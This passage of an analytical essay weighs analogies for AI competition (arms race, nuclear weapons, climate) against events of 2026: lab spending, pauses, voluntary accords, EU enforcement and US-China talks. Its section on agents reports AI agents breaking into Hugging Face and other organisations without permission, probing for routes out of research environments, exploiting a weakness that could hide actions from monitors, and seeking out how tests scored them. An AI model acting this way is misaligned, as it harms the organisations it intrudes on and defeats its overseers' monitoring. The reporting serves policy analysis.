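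His list also has no separate frame for nuclear weapons. A senator who wants a Manhattan Project for AI and a diplomat who wants a treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty might both count as using a war frame, though their aims are nearly opposite. The list is therefore better for studying the tone of a debate than for predicting which policy a speaker will support.

### Choosing the comparison after the policy

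A speaker's choice of frame may result from their policy preferences rather than cause them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American officials and AI companies use talk of a race strategically to oppose regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. A senator who already disliked such rules would have good reason to choose this comparison.

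The dispute over chips is stronger evidence that the race comparison doesn't determine policy. According to Transformer, the Biden administration and Anthropic wanted to win the race by denying China advanced chips. Nvidia and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wanted to win it by spreading American technology abroad. Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic doesn't, which explains their disagreement better than the comparison they share. Both sides could be sincere, since people often find arguments for their own interests convincing.

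Officials can also be sceptical of frightening comparisons. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. Transformer reports that one official later concluded it was just a sales pitch. The article argues one side of the case, and its author is writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view.

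### Ministers and laboratory heads

A small effect on people who read a paragraph online doesn't show that the same words would influence a minister. Ministers have expert advisers, confidential reports and more reason to think carefully. But they may have to decide quickly about a technology they don't understand, and their advisers may all favour the same comparison.

Experience in office does not seem to protect politicians from the influence of wording. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), by Lior Sheffer and colleagues, found that the willingness of elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel to take risks depended strongly on whether the same outcomes were described as gains or losses. This kind of framing differs from analogy, but researchers could use a similar design for AI. They could give officials briefings that are identical except for comparing AI to either the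 atomic bomb or electricity, then ask them to divide a budget between a crash programme, inspections and training.

In the late 1950s, many American politicians mistakenly believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful, but the United States went on to deploy about a thousand of one type alone. The Soviets then built up their own force. This supports the claim that belief in a race can help create one, although in this case the belief came from bad intelligence and fear rather than a metaphor.

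The effect of race talk on developers is harder to determine. The head of an AI laboratory would know about the competition without the metaphor, because competitors release new models every few weeks. The word "race" might still make cutting a safety test seem normal, or help an executive persuade reluctant staff. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to compare what executives say in private with what they tell the public, as Khong did for Johnson's advisers. Most of the companies' internal messages are confidential, although lawsuits sometimes make a few public.

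Public talk of a race can also affect a rival government by revealing what the speaker intends to do, apart from any psychological effect of the wording. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The policy researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is one person's account, but the reaction is reasonable, because officials who read that a rival intends to dominate them have grounds to prepare for it, even if the comparison with a race doesn't persuade them.

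## What the conduct of AI companies and governments shows

Each analogy implies different conduct by AI companies and governments. Their actions are better evidence of which analogy fits than their statements, because they can talk of a race or call for restraint and then act differently. However, outsiders depend on the companies for most of the facts.

| Comparison | What to expect of companies | What to expect of governments |
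|---|---|---|
| Arms race | They spend all they can and never stop while a rival carries on | They deny the rival what it needs and use talks mainly for propaganda |
| Great-power contest | They work closely with their own government | They compete for the lead but try to avoid an accidental war |
| Nuclear weapons | They accept close state control and outside inspection | They negotiate limits that inspectors can check, or threaten each other's projects |
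| Climate change | They make cheap promises and put off expensive ones | They agree on voluntary pledges and review them |
| Social environment | They respond to customers, staff, investors and courts as well as to rivals | They adapt the laws and agencies they already have |

Most of what happened in 2026 is likely under more than one of these comparisons, so it is limited evidence for choosing between them. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the companies are simply racing and that they see AI as a shared danger. If simple racers have a 50% chance of pausing for two weeks, and companies that fear a shared danger have an 80% chance, such a pause raises the probability of the second view only from 50% to 62%. A six-month pause while rivals carried on would be much stronger evidence. If simple racers had a 2% chance of pausing that long and companies that fear a shared danger had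 a 20% chance, it would raise the probability to 91%. No leading company paused for close to six months in 2026.

### Spending, leads and Anthropic's change of policy

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Not all of it is for AI, but it is more than fifteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project after inflation. Either an arms race or ordinary business would explain this spending, since three of the four companies rent out computing power and their customers want more of it. A company raising its budget because a rival had, with no change in demand from its own customers, would be better evidence of a race.

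Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company thinks it needs as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The arms-race models predict this behavior from a company that is close to its rivals and doesn't trust them to stop.

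Suppose every leading company adopted the same rule and counted three months as a significant lead. If the first two companies were two months apart, neither would pause, however dangerous the next AI system looked. If the leader were four months ahead, it could pause for only one month before its lead fell below three. The rule therefore allows a pause only when one company is well ahead, but in two of the models described earlier, the danger is greatest when the race is close.

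A respectable argument for the change is that if only careful companies pause, a careless one will finish first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's precautions matter. But every company can believe that it is the careful one, as the sprinter does in Grace's thin-ice analogy.

Under the rule, a great deal also depends on how long leads last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, so this is also a rough estimate of the gap between the United States and China. It fits badly with Aschenbrenner's picture of a country that falls a few months behind and never catches up. But his claim is about superintelligence, and four months could still be decisive if AI began to improve itself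 very quickly in that time.

The estimate may understate leads. Outsiders can compare only the models they can test, and a company may keep its best model private for months. Developers of open models can also tune them to do well on well-known tests. Still, if four months is about right, secrecy and export controls gain less time than their supporters hope, and a leader that needs a year to make its next model safe can't count on staying ahead that long.

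### The pauses of summer and autumn

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice within three months, which a company that cared only about staying ahead would be reluctant to do while its rivals carried on. The first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI says it immediately halted some uses of its most capable models in its research clusters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the second, a two-week pause in parts of OpenAI's training, after which the largest planned runs stayed on hold. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August.

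The break-in was one reason OpenAI put the training run on hold. Another was early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety and began to rewrite the document that sets out its safety rules.

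The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and stopped internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

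OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

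Neither company waited for the others to stop before pausing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's second pause, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). These pauses count against the crudest version of the arms-race comparison, in which nobody ever stops alone.

This evidence counts for less against a more careful version of the race analogy. Suppose that continuing with weak security gives a company a 20% chance of an accident that would stop its work for 90 days. The expected loss is 18 days, so even a company that cares only about winning would gain from an 11-day pause for repairs, though not from a 60-day one. Such a company is still racing, like a driver who stops to change tyres. OpenAI's two pauses totalled 25 days, about a fifth of a four-month lead, and the actual delay was shorter because the first pause covered only part of the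 company's training.

The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, since an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. But a model that goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product and could expose its maker to lawsuits, so the decision may have had ordinary commercial reasons. Carmakers recall cars with faulty brakes for such reasons, without being in a shared-danger game with their competitors.

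### Rivals, dangers and public pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused after their own systems failed, and what they stopped was closely related to what had failed. This suggests that danger was the immediate cause. A rival's progress could explain why the pauses were short, but not why they happened.

Public pressure is harder to rule out. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI and other leading developers already faced more scrutiny when OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. A Senate inquiry into the break-in can't have caused that pause, because it opened only in September, after the pause had ended, though executives may have seen an inquiry coming. OpenAI's own statement is the evidence that it halted some uses of its models immediately after the incident. If it did, it acted weeks before it could get any public credit for the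 training pause. OpenAI also said that tighter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research. That may well be true, but a company under investigation has good reason to emphasise how much it has given up.

The shelved release is informative here because the news came from a newspaper report. A company that wanted applause would probably have announced it.

Pressure also came from inside the companies. Employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Dario Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.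 Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

One would hope to see a matching pledge in a stag hunt, but the companies matched each other on the step that was least demanding for them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to slow down on its own, which is consistent with Anthropic's February policy. The climate comparison fits well here, because countries have also found it easier to accept reviews than to make deep emissions cuts.

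Embedded evaluators could still be worth having. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A rival or a regulator would want evaluators to check that a company has fixed its faults as well as find them.

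Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not join in. In September he implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Two months later his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, published an essay on the risk of losing control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Wang wants researchers to depart from the "default path", but his essay doesn't commit Meta to any action.

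### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026, AI agents from several companies entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Fortune reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

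The last figure may partly reflect how long OpenAI had been searching its records, which it began doing in July, and a more thorough search will find more. A hundred notices also don't mean a hundred break-ins, because unauthorised activity can be fairly minor. A company that has disclosed nothing may be safer than OpenAI, or it may not have searched its records.

The arms-race and great-power comparisons usually assume that whoever builds the most capable AI will control it. These incidents cast doubt on that assumption because the developers did not fully control systems far weaker than a superintelligence, even in tests they had designed themselves. *Racing to the Precipice* allows for the possibility that the winner will lose control, but people who want to race tend to assume that the winner's AI will work as intended, and they now need to explain why.

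The developers regained control, stopped the agents and repaired their systems, and the immediate damage was limited. The comparison with a new great power therefore goes too far if it suggests independent actors with lasting aims of their own. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them. They were pursuing a version of their assigned task by means that nobody had approved. An official who thinks of AI as a weapon would not have expected that, because weapons don't try to find out how they will be evaluated.

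It is unclear how relevant the incidents are to more advanced AI. Better security might prevent most of them, as it does with human hackers. But more capable agents might also find more ways out, and OpenAI's agents did find ways to reach the live internet when the company asked them to try. OpenAI found no route that its agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, but this is only modestly reassuring because the company designed both the monitors and the test.

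OpenAI was also slow to learn what its agents had done. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

### Voluntary promises and European law

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. Each company promises internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report by Mediafax based on Reuters, gives the deadlines that the White House and the companies agreed on in early December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it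 will introduce controls, including some meant to stop models from unexpectedly getting into digital systems. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum standards in place, and an independent board committee is to meet to review its compliance.

The accord sets dates, which make broken promises easier to notice, and its control on access to digital systems directly addresses what went wrong in the summer. But like the Paris Agreement, it has no penalties. The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, as Enron did.

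The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act (2024). Those rules require makers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, so a developer with revenue of $40 billion could owe $1.2 billion.

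The Act treats an AI model much as older laws treat a product, which is one of the comparisons on Maas's list. It also works a little like a climate club, because it applies to anyone who sells in Europe. It doesn't require the United States or China to sign anything. But by December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, and nobody yet knows whether it would order a leading American model off the market.

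The EU has also retreated in places. Changes that came into force in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Fear of falling behind America and China probably played some part, as the race comparison would suggest. European officials also blamed delays in technical standards, which may have been just as important.

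### The United States and China

In September, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the US had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of economic consultations, part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

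*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese official accounts, which are almost the same. The American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI". The difference is harmless in a press release, but a treaty that limited "superintelligence" would have to define it, and a government could argue for years over whether the word covered all AI or almost none.

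The next exchange was due in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. A later article, udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US-China AI dialogue begins"), dates the meeting to 27 November. There appears to be no public report that it took place. It may have been held quietly or postponed, and a delay of a few weeks would mean little in diplomacy.

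After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. This extends Xi's 2024 understanding with President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes the new agreement. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

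TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Checking would be very difficult, because an inspector who watched an officer press a button could not tell whether the officer had thought about the decision or simply accepted the software's recommendation. In this respect the agreement is much weaker than the nuclear treaties.

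That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms could rent in data centres abroad. According to udn's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識* ("Agreement despite the contest for AI supremacy"), Bessent argued that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, and guessed that China was several years behind in chips. If he is right about chips and Epoch AI is right about models, the US has a long lead in chips that has so far produced only a short lead in models.

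As trading partners that compete for the lead in AI while trying to avoid an accident, the United States and China look more like Cold War rivals during a thaw than like parties to a climate treaty. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and both kept building weapons. On this reading, the United States and China want to make their competition safer, and neither has offered to end it. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also said that the technology had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful", which leaves room for a narrow agreement about accidents.

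Even the incident channel may be hard to use. Public statements do not explain who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Governments can pass on a warning only after a company has noticed the problem and told them. If the target in July had been a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Washington could not have explained the attack until 20 July at the earliest, a week after it ended. Chinese officials would have spent that week deciding whether the United States had attacked them.
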